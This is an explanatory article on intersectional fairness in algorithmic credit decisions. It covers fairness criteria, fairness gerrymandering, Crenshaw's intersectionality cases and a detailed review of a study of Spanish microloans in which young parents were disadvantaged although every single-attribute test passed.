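# Intersectional fairness in algorithmic credit decisions

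## What is an algorithmic credit decision, and how is its fairness measured?

An algorithmic credit decision is the approval or refusal of a loan based on a statistical model's estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. Banks have used such models for decades, but newer ones use far more personal data. Many studies examine whether these models disadvantage women, young people, foreigners or other groups. Most of these studies consider one characteristic at a time, comparing women with men or younger applicants with older ones. Intersectional fairness concerns people who combine several characteristics, such as young single mothers, whom a model may treat worse than any of the separate comparisons would suggest.

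A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or age, that the law restricts lenders from basing decisions on. A sensitive attribute is any characteristic that someone examines for unfairness, including those the law does not protect, such as single parenthood. A subgroup consists of everyone who shares a particular combination of two or more sensitive attributes. A single-attribute test checks fairness by comparing groups defined by only one attribute.

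### From application to decision

*Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023) describes the data that an online lender in Spain, which makes loans of up to €700, has on its borrowers. The application form supplies the loan amount, stated income, rent, job, education and email address, whose domain is also a variable. The credit bureau Equifax adds a risk rating and a count of earlier credit operations. Bank transactions show the lowest balance, mean monthly income, number of grocery and hospital payments, share of spending that goes on gambling, and number of loans from competitors. The lender also records the browser, operating system, language and screen resolution of the applicant's device. In total, it has 3,123 variables per borrower, of which about 2,900 come from the bank account.

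To turn these variables into a prediction, the lender needs past loans with known outcomes. Each record pairs a borrower's variables with a label, 1 for a loan repaid and 0 for a default, and a fitting procedure searches for the rule that best predicts the label. The traditional rule is logistic regression, which gives each variable a fixed weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. Kim and colleagues instead used XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether monthly income is above a certain amount or whether another loan is outstanding, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Because one split follows another, the effect of one variable can depend on the value of another. Kim and colleagues cut the variables to 376, fitted the model on 70% of the loans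 and measured its performance on the other 30%, or 38,837 loans, which were not used in the fitting.

The model estimates the probability that a new applicant will repay, and the lender chooses the cut-off for approval. If the lender earns €100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €400 on a default, a loan with repayment probability p earns 100p − 400(1 − p) euros on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. The lender would therefore refuse an applicant with a probability of 0.76, although about three in four people with that score would have repaid. Even with an accurate model, lenders routinely refuse people who would have repaid, and much of the argument about fairness is about who is wrongly refused.

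Models of this kind are spreading among large European banks, though from a low base. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a European Central Bank (ECB) newsletter, reports that banks' use of AI, including for credit scoring, rose strongly between 2023 and 2024. ECB staff then held workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025. The newsletter's annex, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025), reports that ten of these banks used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of the large banks that reported such use. This implies that about 15 of the 110 large banks in the 2024 data reported using AI for credit scoring. The figure probably understates the use of statistical scoring, because it was still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the European Union's AI Act. The workshop banks mostly used decision-tree models, and none used generative AI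 to score credit. In most lending the model informed a human decision, but banks often fully automated decisions on small retail loans.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Every applicant is either approved or refused, and would either repay or default, which makes four classes. The table below gives invented figures for 1,000 applicants aged 25 or over and 1,000 under 25.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
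|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over, approved | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| 25 or over, refused | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Under 25, approved | 560 | 90 | 650 |
| Under 25, refused | 140 | 210 | 350 |

It gives four rates, shown here for the older group. The approval rate is the share of all applicants the model approves, 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The true positive rate is the approval rate among applicants who would repay, 720 of 800, or 90%. The false positive rate is the approval rate among those who would default, 80 of 200, or 40%. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, 720 of 800, which also happens to be 90%. The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because they share a numerator, but the true positive rate is a share of the applicants who would repay, while precision is a share of those approved.

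A real lender cannot fill in the whole table. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) point out in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* that credit data have selective labels, meaning that a lender sees repayment or default only on the loans it granted, so it cannot know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers work around this by applying a new model to loans the lender granted in the past and checking which ones the model would have refused. The resulting table is complete, but it describes only people who passed an earlier screening. If that screening was harsher on one group, its members in the data are not typical of the group's applicants, and the error rates measured on them may not hold for new applicants.

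### Three criteria of fairness

Hurlin and colleagues count more than twenty definitions of fairness that researchers have proposed. Most comparisons between groups are based on three criteria. In the formulas, A is the sensitive attribute, and a and b are two of its values. Y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not. Ŷ is 1 if the model approves and 0 if it refuses.

Independence means equal approval rates:

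P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The vertical bar means "given". In the table, 80% of the older applicants and 65% of the younger ones are approved, so independence fails by 15 percentage points. This comparison does not use data on actual repayment.

Separation means equal error rates. Among people who would repay, and again among people who would default, the chance of approval has to be the same in both groups:

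P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The true positive rate is 90% for older applicants and 80% (560 of 700) for younger ones. The false positive rates are 40% and 30% (90 of 300), respectively. Separation fails because both rates differ by ten percentage points between the groups. The model refuses one in ten older applicants who would have repaid and one in five younger ones. Equality of opportunity, a weaker version of separation, requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay.

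Sufficiency starts from the decision and compares what happens afterwards. People who received the same decision should repay at the same rate, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | A = a, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Y = 1 | A = b, Ŷ = ŷ), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

Among approved applicants, 90% of the older group and about 86% of the younger group repay. Among refused applicants, 40% of each group would repay (80 of 200 older and 140 of 350 younger applicants). Sufficiency therefore nearly holds, even though the model wrongly refuses creditworthy younger applicants twice as often as creditworthy older ones.

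Kim and colleagues connect the choice of criterion to beliefs about the data. Someone who thinks that groups are alike underneath, and that recorded differences come from unequal conditions or biased measurement, has reason to want equal approval rates. Someone who thinks the differences in repayment are real will compare error rates or repayment after approval. A model that predicted every repayment perfectly would satisfy separation and sufficiency, but it would satisfy independence only if the groups repaid equally often. In the table, the repayment rate, which the fairness literature calls the base rate, is 80% for the older applicants and 70% for the younger. When repayment rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot meet all the criteria at once.

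For credit, Kim and colleagues choose separation, which requires equal error rates across groups. It accounts for both rejecting applicants who would have repaid and approving loans that borrowers cannot repay, which harms the borrower as well as the lender. The choice depends on what the outcome label Y records. If Y is a loan officer's past decision instead of actual repayment, equal error rates show only that the model reproduces the officer's decisions equally well for both groups.

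To reduce separation to a single number, analysts often use the average odds difference, half the sum of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates:

average odds difference = ½ [(TPR_b − TPR_a) + (FPR_b − FPR_a)]

With the younger group as b, this gives ½ [(80 − 90) + (30 − 40)], or −10 percentage points. Zero means no average difference, and a negative figure means that group b is approved less often, on average, than people in group a with the same repayment outcome. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel. If the younger group's false positive rate had been 50% instead of 30%, the measure would have been zero, even though creditworthy young applicants would still have been approved 10 percentage points less often than creditworthy applicants in group a. The formula also treats every approval as a benefit, including a loan that ends in default, so it is safer to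 read the result alongside the two gaps.

The best-known threshold for independence comes from hiring. Under the United States' 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which Hurlin and colleagues quote, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In credit, this four-fifths rule means that a group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The younger applicants pass because their approval rate of 65% is 81% of the highest group's 80%. However, their refusal rate is 35% against 20%, or 1.75 times as high. The rule also does not account for the number of applicants, so a few decisions can change the result for a small group. Hurlin and colleagues propose replacing such fixed thresholds with statistical tests that allow for chance.

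### Why leaving out sex or age is not enough

Removing sensitive attributes from the inputs, as Kim and colleagues did before fitting their model, may make many models much fairer, but some can remain unfair. Hurlin and colleagues tested the effect of removing gender on a database of retail borrowers. They rejected the hypothesis that the models were fair when gender was among the inputs. Without gender, most of the models passed on every fairness measure they considered, but some of the highly non-linear ones still failed. The settings chosen before fitting also strongly affected the result, so two versions of one method, built from the same data without gender, can differ in fairness.

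The failures occur because the remaining inputs can act as proxies, meaning that they reveal a sensitive attribute, either alone or in combination. A flexible model can pick up combinations that a simple weighted sum would miss. The passes also call for caution, since a statistical test that finds no gap may have had too few cases to detect one. Leaving sex or age out of the model is no reason to leave it out of the audit, because a lender with no record of its applicants' sex or age cannot draw up the table above and has no direct way of knowing whether the remedy worked.

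### Crenshaw and *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*

All the measures so far compare two groups that differ in one attribute. The classic objection to considering only one attribute comes from *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989), which introduced the idea of intersectionality. Crenshaw argued that American courts in employment cases looked at discrimination along a "single axis", race or sex, and so overlooked Black women, who could face both kinds.

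One of the cases Crenshaw discussed, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), arose from layoffs at a General Motors plant in St. Louis. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, the plant employed only one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. None of the women who worked in the room that made seats and upholstery was Black. The plant hired six Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, the company cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 by seniority, laying off the most recent hires first. About a quarter of all workers lost their jobs, including every Black woman except the janitor.

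Five Black women sued General Motors, arguing that its seniority rule carried forward its earlier refusal to hire Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri said it would hear a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed, in part because General Motors had employed women since before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The judge dismissed the race claim without prejudice, so the women could bring it again, and suggested that they join another race case against the company. He feared that recognising Black women as a separate class would open the way to new protected classes by mere "permutation and combination". On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning. It upheld part of the outcome on other grounds and sent part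 of the case back.

Crenshaw criticized the trial court for treating white women's employment as representative of all women's. The comparison by sex showed no discrimination because the women the company had hired were white. Crenshaw compared Black women to someone standing at a crossroads, where a car may come from any direction, or from several at once. Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women or as Black men, and often they face both kinds together. Sometimes they also suffer a harm as Black women that is more than the sum of the two. The statistical counterpart of this last case is an interaction, the part of a subgroup's outcome that the separate effects of its attributes do not account for.

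Another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, shows that a narrowly defined group may match a complaint exactly and still be too small to prove it. The court did not let the plaintiff, a Black woman passed over for promotion, represent all women, noting that the original complaint was of discrimination against a Black woman. She could then use only the statistics on Black women, who held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts. The court observed that two more promotions would have brought them up to the expected number, and it declined to find disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects.

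A 2023 review by Kim and colleagues found that studies of fairness in lending tended to examine only one attribute per data set. Hurlin and colleagues tested for gender. Kozodoi and colleagues compared fairness methods on seven credit data sets, but divided applicants only by age, with the cutoff at 25. Neither design could detect a model that treated young women worse than one would expect from its separate results for women and for young applicants.

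## How can a lender pass every single-attribute test and still fail a subgroup?

A group's approval rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by the number of applicants in each. If A is age and C is a second sensitive attribute, such as parenthood, then:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ_c P(C = c | A = a) × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, C = c)

The sum runs over the values of C. The first factor is the share of age group a that has value c, and the second is the approval rate of that subgroup. A single-attribute test on age compares only the left-hand side across age groups. A low rate in one subgroup can be hidden in this comparison because a high rate elsewhere in the group offsets it, or because the subgroup is too small to move the average. Error rates can hide subgroup differences in the same way, since a group's true positive rate is the average of its subgroups' true positive rates, weighted by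 the number of applicants in each who would repay.

### Offsetting rates

Suppose that a lender has equal numbers of applicants in four subgroups and approves them at these rates:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 25 or over | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| All ages | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The model satisfies independence exactly for sex and for age, but young women's approval rate is 30 percentage points below young men's. Among older applicants, the gap is equally large but favors women. When the four subgroups are the same size, any model that passes both tests exactly must approve young women and older men at the same rate, and young men and older women at the same rate. The tests don't limit how far apart those two rates can be.

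*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example, a hypothetical model that accepts all Black men, all white women and nobody else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts 50% of each race and 50% of each gender, but no Black women or white men. The paper calls it fairness gerrymandering when a model appears fair on each predefined group but badly violates the same criterion for some combination of attributes. As *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains, the name alludes to politicians who draw electoral districts so that the results look fair but favour one party.

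Fairness gerrymandering can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a lender approves 40% of young women and 60% of each of the other three subgroups, again of equal size. Women's approval rate is 50% and men's is 60%. The lender closes this gap by approving more of the women who just missed the cut-off. These women all happen to be 25 or over, so older women's rate rises to 80%. The approval rate is now 70% for older applicants and 50% for younger ones. The lender closes that gap by raising young men's rate to 80% and lowering older men's to 40%. All four single-attribute rates are now 60%, but young women's rate is still 40%.

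*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, found the problem in real data. Models trained to maximize accuracy under only single-attribute constraints were still substantially unfair to subgroups.

A lender that passes tests on every pair of attributes can still fail a subgroup defined by three. Suppose age, sex and parenthood divide applicants into eight equal subgroups. The lender approves 40% of applicants who have one or three of the characteristics "under 25", "female" and "parent", and 70% of the rest. It therefore approves 40% of young mothers and 70% of young childless women, which averages 55% for young women. Every other group defined by two of the attributes also averages 55%. But no imperfect model could pass a test on every conceivable group, because a critic could always define a group as the people whom the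 model misjudged. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a reasonably simple rule based on protected attributes can pick out.

### A subgroup too small to move the average

Offsetting requires a subgroup with an unusually high rate. A small subgroup can disappear without one, as in this example with 10,000 applicants:

| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
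| 25 or over, no children | 5,000 | 3,250 | 65% |
| 25 or over, with children | 4,000 | 2,600 | 65% |
| Under 25, no children | 900 | 585 | 65% |
| Under 25, with children | 100 | 45 | 45% |

The approval rate is 63% for applicants under 25 and 65% for older ones, a gap of 2 points. It is 64.5% for parents and 65% for people without children, a gap of about half a point. But the rate for young parents is 20 points lower than for everyone else. Each single-attribute gap equals this 20-point shortfall multiplied by young parents' share of the group. They make up 10% of young applicants, which gives 2 points, and 2.4% of parents, which gives about half a point.

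The model easily passes the four-fifths rule on each attribute, since young applicants are approved at 97% of the older group's rate and parents at 99% of the rate for people without children. Young parents, however, are approved at only 69% of the rate of the other subgroups. Even if the lender refused all 100 young parents, the approval rate for the young would be 58.5%, still 90% of the older group's. The statistical tests that Hurlin and colleagues prefer to fixed thresholds would also miss the problem if the lender applied them to age alone. With these numbers, an age gap of at least 2 points would occur by chance about one time in five, while a 20-point shortfall among the 100 young parents would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

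Equal treatment of subgroups does guarantee equal treatment of the larger groups. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, derive this from the law of total probability, the rule behind the formula above. A larger group's approval rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so the gap between two larger groups cannot exceed the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups. The guarantee covers only audits that include every subgroup. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, point out that ignoring subgroups with too few people can leave single-attribute gaps, so they check the larger subgroups and the single attributes together. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, report that even recent bias audits mostly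 ignore combinations of attributes.

### Disadvantages that add up and disadvantages that interact

A subgroup can also fare badly because two ordinary disadvantages add up. Suppose that four equal subgroups have approval rates of 70% for older men, 60% for older women, 60% for young men and 50% for young women. Being young costs 10 points and being a woman costs 10 points, so young women are 20 points behind older men. If young women's rate were 35% instead, they would lose a further 15 points that the separate effects do not account for. In percentage points, the interaction is:

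interaction = p(both) − p(first only) − p(second only) + p(neither)

Here p is the approval rate of people with both characteristics, only one, or neither. The interaction is 50 − 60 − 60 + 70 = 0 when the disadvantages simply add up, and −15 when young women's rate is 35%. It is −60 in the offsetting example and −20 for the young parents.

If disadvantages are purely additive, with no interaction between attributes, and every single-attribute gap is exactly zero, the subgroups have equal approval rates too. But real tests allow some tolerance, so they can miss additive disadvantages. In the example with rates of 70%, 60%, 60% and 50%, the approval rate is 55% for women and 65% for men, and likewise 55% for younger applicants and 65% for older ones. Each ratio is 85%, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but young women's approval rate is only 71% of older men's.

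Researchers disagree about whether additive disadvantage counts as intersectional. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, reserve the term for an interaction without any single-attribute gaps. They call purely additive disadvantage "multiple" discrimination, and a mixture of the two "compounded". The offsetting example is intersectional by this definition. The young parents example is compounded because it has small gaps for age and parenthood, although neither youth nor parenthood on its own lowers anyone's chances.

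*Understanding unequal ageing*, an article on inequality in later life, takes the broader view that intersectional disadvantage can exist without an interaction. In health research, differences between subgroups are often large and mostly additive. Being refused a loan harms a young woman equally whether her disadvantages add up or interact. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because closing each separate gap would remove an additive disadvantage but could leave an interaction untouched.

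Existing measures of subgroup unfairness do not distinguish the separate effects of each attribute from the interaction between attributes. Kanubala and Valera tested four such measures on artificial sets of 10,000 loan decisions in which they controlled the source of the bias. All four rose steadily when the researchers strengthened the separate effects, and also when they strengthened only the interaction. A high score therefore shows that some subgroup is behind, but not which kind of bias is responsible. Kanubala and Valera also report that the measures react more strongly to additive bias, which comes from the separate effects, but this finding is less secure because it depends on how strong they made each kind of bias.

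### Percentage points or odds

Whether disadvantages exceed their sum can depend on the scale of measurement. Many studies use odds, the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal, because logistic regression works with them. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. On this scale, two effects combine without interaction if their odds ratios multiply. Consider these invented rates:

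| | Approval rate | Odds of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither young nor a parent | 90% | 9.00 |
| Young only | 70% | 2.33 |
| Parent only | 70% | 2.33 |
| Young and a parent | 45% | 0.82 |

Youth and parenthood each lower the approval rate by 20 percentage points, so one would expect a rate of 50% for young parents. Their actual rate is 45%, 5 points worse than expected. In odds, youth and parenthood each multiply the starting value of 9 by 0.26, so together they should reduce it to 0.60, an approval rate of about 38%. By this measure, young parents do better than expected.

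The same reversal occurs in real lung cancer data in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014). Among non-smokers, the risk was 0.11% without asbestos exposure and 0.67% with it. Among smokers, it was 0.95% without exposure and 4.5% with it. The combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by about 3 percentage points, but the odds ratio for both together is only 0.8 times the product of the separate odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol note that if both factors affect the outcome, an interaction must appear in differences or ratios of risk. Finding one on some scale is therefore not very informative.

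For decisions about whom to help, they recommend always examining differences, because these correspond to numbers of people. The same applies to credit, where a difference of 5 percentage points means five more refusals per 100 young parents. A study that reports no interaction in a logistic regression may still have a sizeable one in percentage points. However, the choice of scale does not affect the two main examples. In the first, being a woman lowers approval among young applicants and raises it among older ones, whether measured in percentage points or odds. In the second, youth and parenthood have no effect separately, so there are no separate effects to add or multiply.

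### Defining the effect causally

The interactions so far are patterns in approval rates, which may have other explanations. For example, if young parents tend to request larger loans, loan size could explain some of their shortfall. *Causally interpreting intersectionality theory* (Bright, Malinsky and Thompson, 2016) proposes reading some central claims about intersectionality as claims about cause and effect. The paper uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to represent these claims so that researchers can test them against data. In credit, a causal interaction between youth and parenthood would mean that having a child changes a young applicant's chance of approval by a different amount than it changes an older applicant's.

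Bright and colleagues also respond to concerns about treating membership in a demographic group as a cause. An auditor can change the age on a credit application and run the model again, but this measures only the direct effect of the age field. Proxies for age, such as time in a job and length of credit record, stay the same, so a model without age among its inputs would pass even if it refused many young people for their short credit records.

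### What single-attribute results can guarantee

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, ask when single-attribute results limit the unfairness between subgroups. To score a pair of groups, they divide one group's probability of receiving a given decision by the other's, take the logarithm and ignore its sign, so equal probabilities score 0. An attribute's unfairness is the highest score across all pairs of its groups and all decisions. Intersectional unfairness is the highest score across all pairs of subgroups and all decisions.

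They prove that intersectional unfairness is at most the sum of the single-attribute scores, provided that two conditions hold. The attributes must be independent of one another among all applicants, so that knowing someone's age gives no information about that person's sex or parenthood. They must also be independent among approved applicants, and again among refused ones. A young woman's chance of approval then follows from the single-attribute rates:

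P(approved | young woman) = P(approved) × [P(approved | young) / P(approved)] × [P(approved | woman) / P(approved)]

The same formula applies to refusals. The offsetting example meets the first condition but not the second, because 36% of approved women are under 25, compared with 64% of approved men. The example with young parents fails the first condition, because 10% of young applicants have children, compared with 44% of older applicants.

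When a lender can only approve or refuse, both conditions can hold exactly only if at most one of the attributes affects approval. Suppose that a lender approves 50% of all applicants, 45% of women and 45% of the young. The formula gives young women a 40.5% chance of approval (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) and a 60.5% chance of refusal (0.5 × 1.1 × 1.1). These add up to 101%, so the two conditions cannot both hold exactly. Molina and Loiseau call the conditions too strong to expect in practice.

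Their second result does not require the attributes to be independent. It adds a penalty that grows with the dependence between attributes, and it covers only a chosen share of comparisons between randomly drawn people. If that share is 90%, the penalty is about nine times their measure of dependence. With a dependence of 0.025, the penalty alone would be about 0.22, the score that corresponds to a ratio of four-fifths. The young parents are 1% of applicants in the example, so all comparisons involving them could also fall within the 10% that the guarantee leaves out.

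Molina and Loiseau tested their methods on 1990 US census records of about 2.5 million people, using sets of eight protected attributes and a model that predicted poverty. The guaranteed limits were far above the actual unfairness, but an estimate that added up single-attribute scores was reasonably close on average. That estimate failed on artificial data with ten attributes and randomly generated subgroup rates. Each single-attribute rate was an average over 512 subgroups, so the high and low rates largely cancelled out and the estimate was close to zero. On the census data, the estimate improved when Molina and Loiseau treated combinations such as age and sex as one attribute wherever they had enough records to measure the subgroups directly.

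## What did a study of 129,457 Spanish microloans find?

Kim and colleagues found a pattern in real loans much like the invented example of young parents above. They tested a credit model on the Spanish online lender's records, and it passed every fairness test that checked one attribute at a time. But its results were much less favourable for young borrowers who had children or were married than for comparable groups. There were too few of these borrowers to change the overall result for young people.

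### The data and the model

The records cover 129,457 borrowers who took out loans between 2013 and 2019. They include each borrower's gender, age, number of children and personal status (single, married, divorced or widowed), and whether the borrower was a single parent. Kim and colleagues split borrowers by age at 25, following an earlier study that had found this cut-off gave the most scope for discrimination. They grouped the number of children into none, one or two, and three or more, and left out the 2,542 widowed borrowers because there were too few to compare.

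None of these attributes went into the model. To cut the 3,123 variables to 376, the researchers first dropped variables that were strongly correlated with others. They then kept the 30 most predictive variables in each large category of data and all remaining variables in the smaller ones. They trained the model on equal numbers of repaid and defaulted loans.

The model correctly predicted the outcomes of 70.4% of the held-back test loans. This is a modest gain over predicting that every borrower would repay, which would have been right about 65% of the time. The model's area under the curve (AUC), a measure that does not depend on where the lender sets its cut-off, was 0.733. This means that if one picks a repaid loan and a defaulted loan at random, the model gives the repaid loan the higher score about 73% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

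Kim and colleagues do not report what probability of repayment the model required for approval, but their other figures imply that it approved about 76% of borrowers, including 86% of those who repaid and 59% of those who defaulted. These estimates follow from the model's accuracy, the share of borrowers who repaid, and the model's F1 score (a kind of average of precision and the true positive rate) of 0.790.

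Gaps between groups vary from one test sample to another, so the researchers drew 500 random samples from the test loans (bootstrapping) and averaged the gaps. They counted a gap as fair if it lay between −0.10 and 0.10 (10 percentage points either way).

### The single-attribute tests

Each figure in the table below is the first group's result minus the second's, so a negative figure means the first group did worse. The three columns correspond to independence, separation and sufficiency.

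| Groups compared | Approval rate | Average odds difference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.003 | 0.009 | −0.016 |
| Under 25 and older | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| One or two children and none | −0.002 | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| Three or more children and none | −0.030 | −0.031 | 0.008 |
| Single parents and everyone else | −0.033 | −0.026 | −0.011 |
| Single and married | −0.049 | −0.044 | −0.004 |
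| Divorced and married | −0.082 | −0.066 | −0.023 |

All 21 figures are within the limits. The widest gaps are between divorced and married borrowers, with an approval rate 8.2 points lower for the divorced. Gender and age have almost no effect on the approval rate or the average odds difference.

The small gender gap surprised Kim and colleagues because earlier studies of credit data had often found larger gaps. They speculate that microfinance, which often has a charitable aim of reaching people banks turn away, may favour women. They give no evidence that this lender, where women made up 41% of borrowers, had such an aim.

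### Two attributes at a time

Kim and colleagues then calculated the average odds difference within narrower groups, comparing, for example, younger and older borrowers among married people only. Six of the 40 comparisons fell outside the limits:

| Groups compared | Among | Average odds difference | Size of the disadvantaged subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 and older | Married | −0.151 | 583 |
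| Three or more children and none | Under 25 | −0.144 | 36 |
| One or two children and none | Under 25 | −0.140 | 1,431 |
| Three or more children and none | Single | −0.123 | 836 |
| Under 25 and older | One or two children | −0.121 | 1,431 |
| Single parents and everyone else | Under 25 | −0.121 | 1,168 |

The subgroup sizes are for the full dataset. The test set would contain about 30% of each subgroup, or roughly 175 young married borrowers and 11 young borrowers with three or more children, so the second row can hardly support any conclusion.

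The six failures involve overlapping groups. In this study, a "single parent" is a borrower whose personal status is single and who has children. The numbers of single parents with one or two children (15,575) and with three or more (836) exactly match the numbers of single borrowers with children. Single parenthood therefore combines two attributes, and "young single parent" combines three. The 1,168 young single parents make up 80% of all young borrowers with children, so four of the six rows largely describe the same people.

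This definition also leaves out 11,629 divorced borrowers with children, many of whom would usually count as single parents. It may include unmarried parents who live with a partner, because none of the four personal statuses covers them. The result is therefore better evidence about unmarried parents than about people raising children alone.

The age test did not detect the disadvantage of young parents because they were a small part of the young group. Among borrowers without children, the average odds difference between younger and older people was 0.023, slightly in favour of the young. Childless borrowers made up 91% of the under-25s, so their small advantage outweighed the 12-point disadvantage of young borrowers with one or two children, and the overall difference was 0.006.

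The test on children also hid a real case of offsetting rates. Compared with borrowers without children, those with one or two children did worse by 0.065 if they were single and better by 0.076 if they were married. These gaps nearly cancel, leaving an overall gap of −0.004. Neither exceeds 0.10, so neither counts as a failure, even though they differ from each other by 0.14. Testing each gap separately against a fixed limit can therefore miss an interaction even when the auditor has the right subgroups.

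The gap between women and men was small in every subgroup. The largest was −0.042, between mothers and fathers of three or more children. The gap between borrowers with three or more children and childless borrowers was −0.062 among women but only −0.001 among men. These figures are within the limits, but they suggest that the near-zero result for gender does not hold equally for all women.

Kim and colleagues did not compare divorced or single borrowers with married ones within each age group, gender or family size, even though marital status had the widest gap of any single attribute. It is therefore unknown whether, for instance, divorced women fared worse than married women by more than the overall gap.

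The average odds difference alone does not show whether the model refused more young parents who repaid. Kim and colleagues plot the true and false positive rates separately for three of the pairings, including age with single parenthood. They conclude that the model did refuse a higher share of creditworthy borrowers in the disadvantaged groups.

### The same pattern in repayment

The interaction is already visible in the repayment records, before any model is involved:

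| | No children | One or two children | Three or more children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 64.8% of 15,143 | 51.9% of 1,431 | 44% of 36 |
| 25 or over | 64.9% of 60,105 | 64.6% of 47,144 | 63.0% of 5,598 |

Young borrowers without children and older borrowers with one or two children both repaid about as often as older borrowers without children. Only young borrowers with one or two children repaid much less often. Applied to repayment rates, the interaction formula from the previous section gives 51.9 − 64.8 − 64.6 + 64.9, or about −13 percentage points. With 1,431 people in the subgroup, chance is a very unlikely explanation. As in the invented example, the choice of scale hardly matters.

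Early marriage seems to go with lower repayment even without children, at least among this lender's customers, so parenthood is not the whole explanation. Young married borrowers repaid at 52%, against 66% for older married ones, and fewer than 300 of the 583 young married borrowers can have had children. The published counts also allow a comparison that Kim and colleagues did not make. Among under-25s without children, 65% of the single borrowers repaid, but only 55% of the 412 who were married, divorced or widowed. Kim and colleagues suggest that young parents may have less stable finances, more responsibilities and unfinished education, but they did not test these explanations.

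Lower repayment may well be why the model gave these groups lower scores. It does not by itself explain a gap in the average odds difference, which compares people with the same outcome, and whether it would justify such a gap is disputed.

### More data narrowed the single-attribute gaps

Lenders' use of bank transactions and device data raises the worry that more intrusive data will worsen discrimination. Kim and colleagues compared their full model with three that used less information. The traditional model used only application and credit bureau data, and the other two added either device data or bank transactions. The table gives each model's AUC and average odds differences, calculated by adding the published changes to the full model's results.

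| Data used | AUC | Women and men | Under 25 and older | Divorced and married |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.658 | 0.065 | −0.031 | −0.109 |
| Traditional and device | 0.675 | 0.060 | −0.041 | −0.099 |
| Traditional and bank | 0.728 | 0.019 | 0.010 | −0.065 |
| All | 0.733 | 0.009 | 0.006 | −0.066 |

The traditional model had the widest marital gap and failed the test for divorced borrowers. Its approval-rate gap between divorced and married people was −0.121, which was also outside the limits, while the full model's was −0.082. Bank transaction data accounted for most of the improvement in both prediction and fairness. Device data improved prediction much less and left the gaps about as wide as before.

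This comparison has two limits. The models probably approved different shares of borrowers (the same calculation gives 76% for the full model and about 87% for the traditional one), and gaps between groups can change with the share approved. More importantly, Kim and colleagues tested combinations of attributes only on the full model. Bank data may have helped divorced borrowers as a group while helping young parents less, or even harming them.

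Leaving out the sensitive attributes did not keep family circumstances out of the data. The lender's original variables include total income, income per person, loan amount and loan amount per person. Dividing total income by income per person gives the size of the household. Removing correlated variables may have broken up such pairs, but whatever remained of them would have given the model some information about children.

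Three of the four researchers also tested how much bank data can reveal about applicants to a British lender. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged*, a companion study of about 100,000 applicants, Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos (2023) trained models to guess personal characteristics that a lender might leave out. The best models identified women and people with children, each with an AUC of 0.917. However, the models used more than bank transactions. Being a woman and having a child were each the strongest predictor of the other, so a lender that removed both characteristics would find each harder to guess than these scores suggest.

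### Errors and gaps in the published results

Several of the published figures contradict one another. The most important contradiction concerns single parents, whose overall average odds difference was −0.026, even though the gap was wider among both women (−0.063) and men (−0.074). The overall gap can be smaller than both only if single parents and other borrowers differ in gender mix and the model treats women and men differently. Women made up 55% of single parents and 39% of other borrowers, so the model would have had to favour women by more than 25 points to bring the overall gap down to −0.026, but the reported gender difference is 0.9 points.

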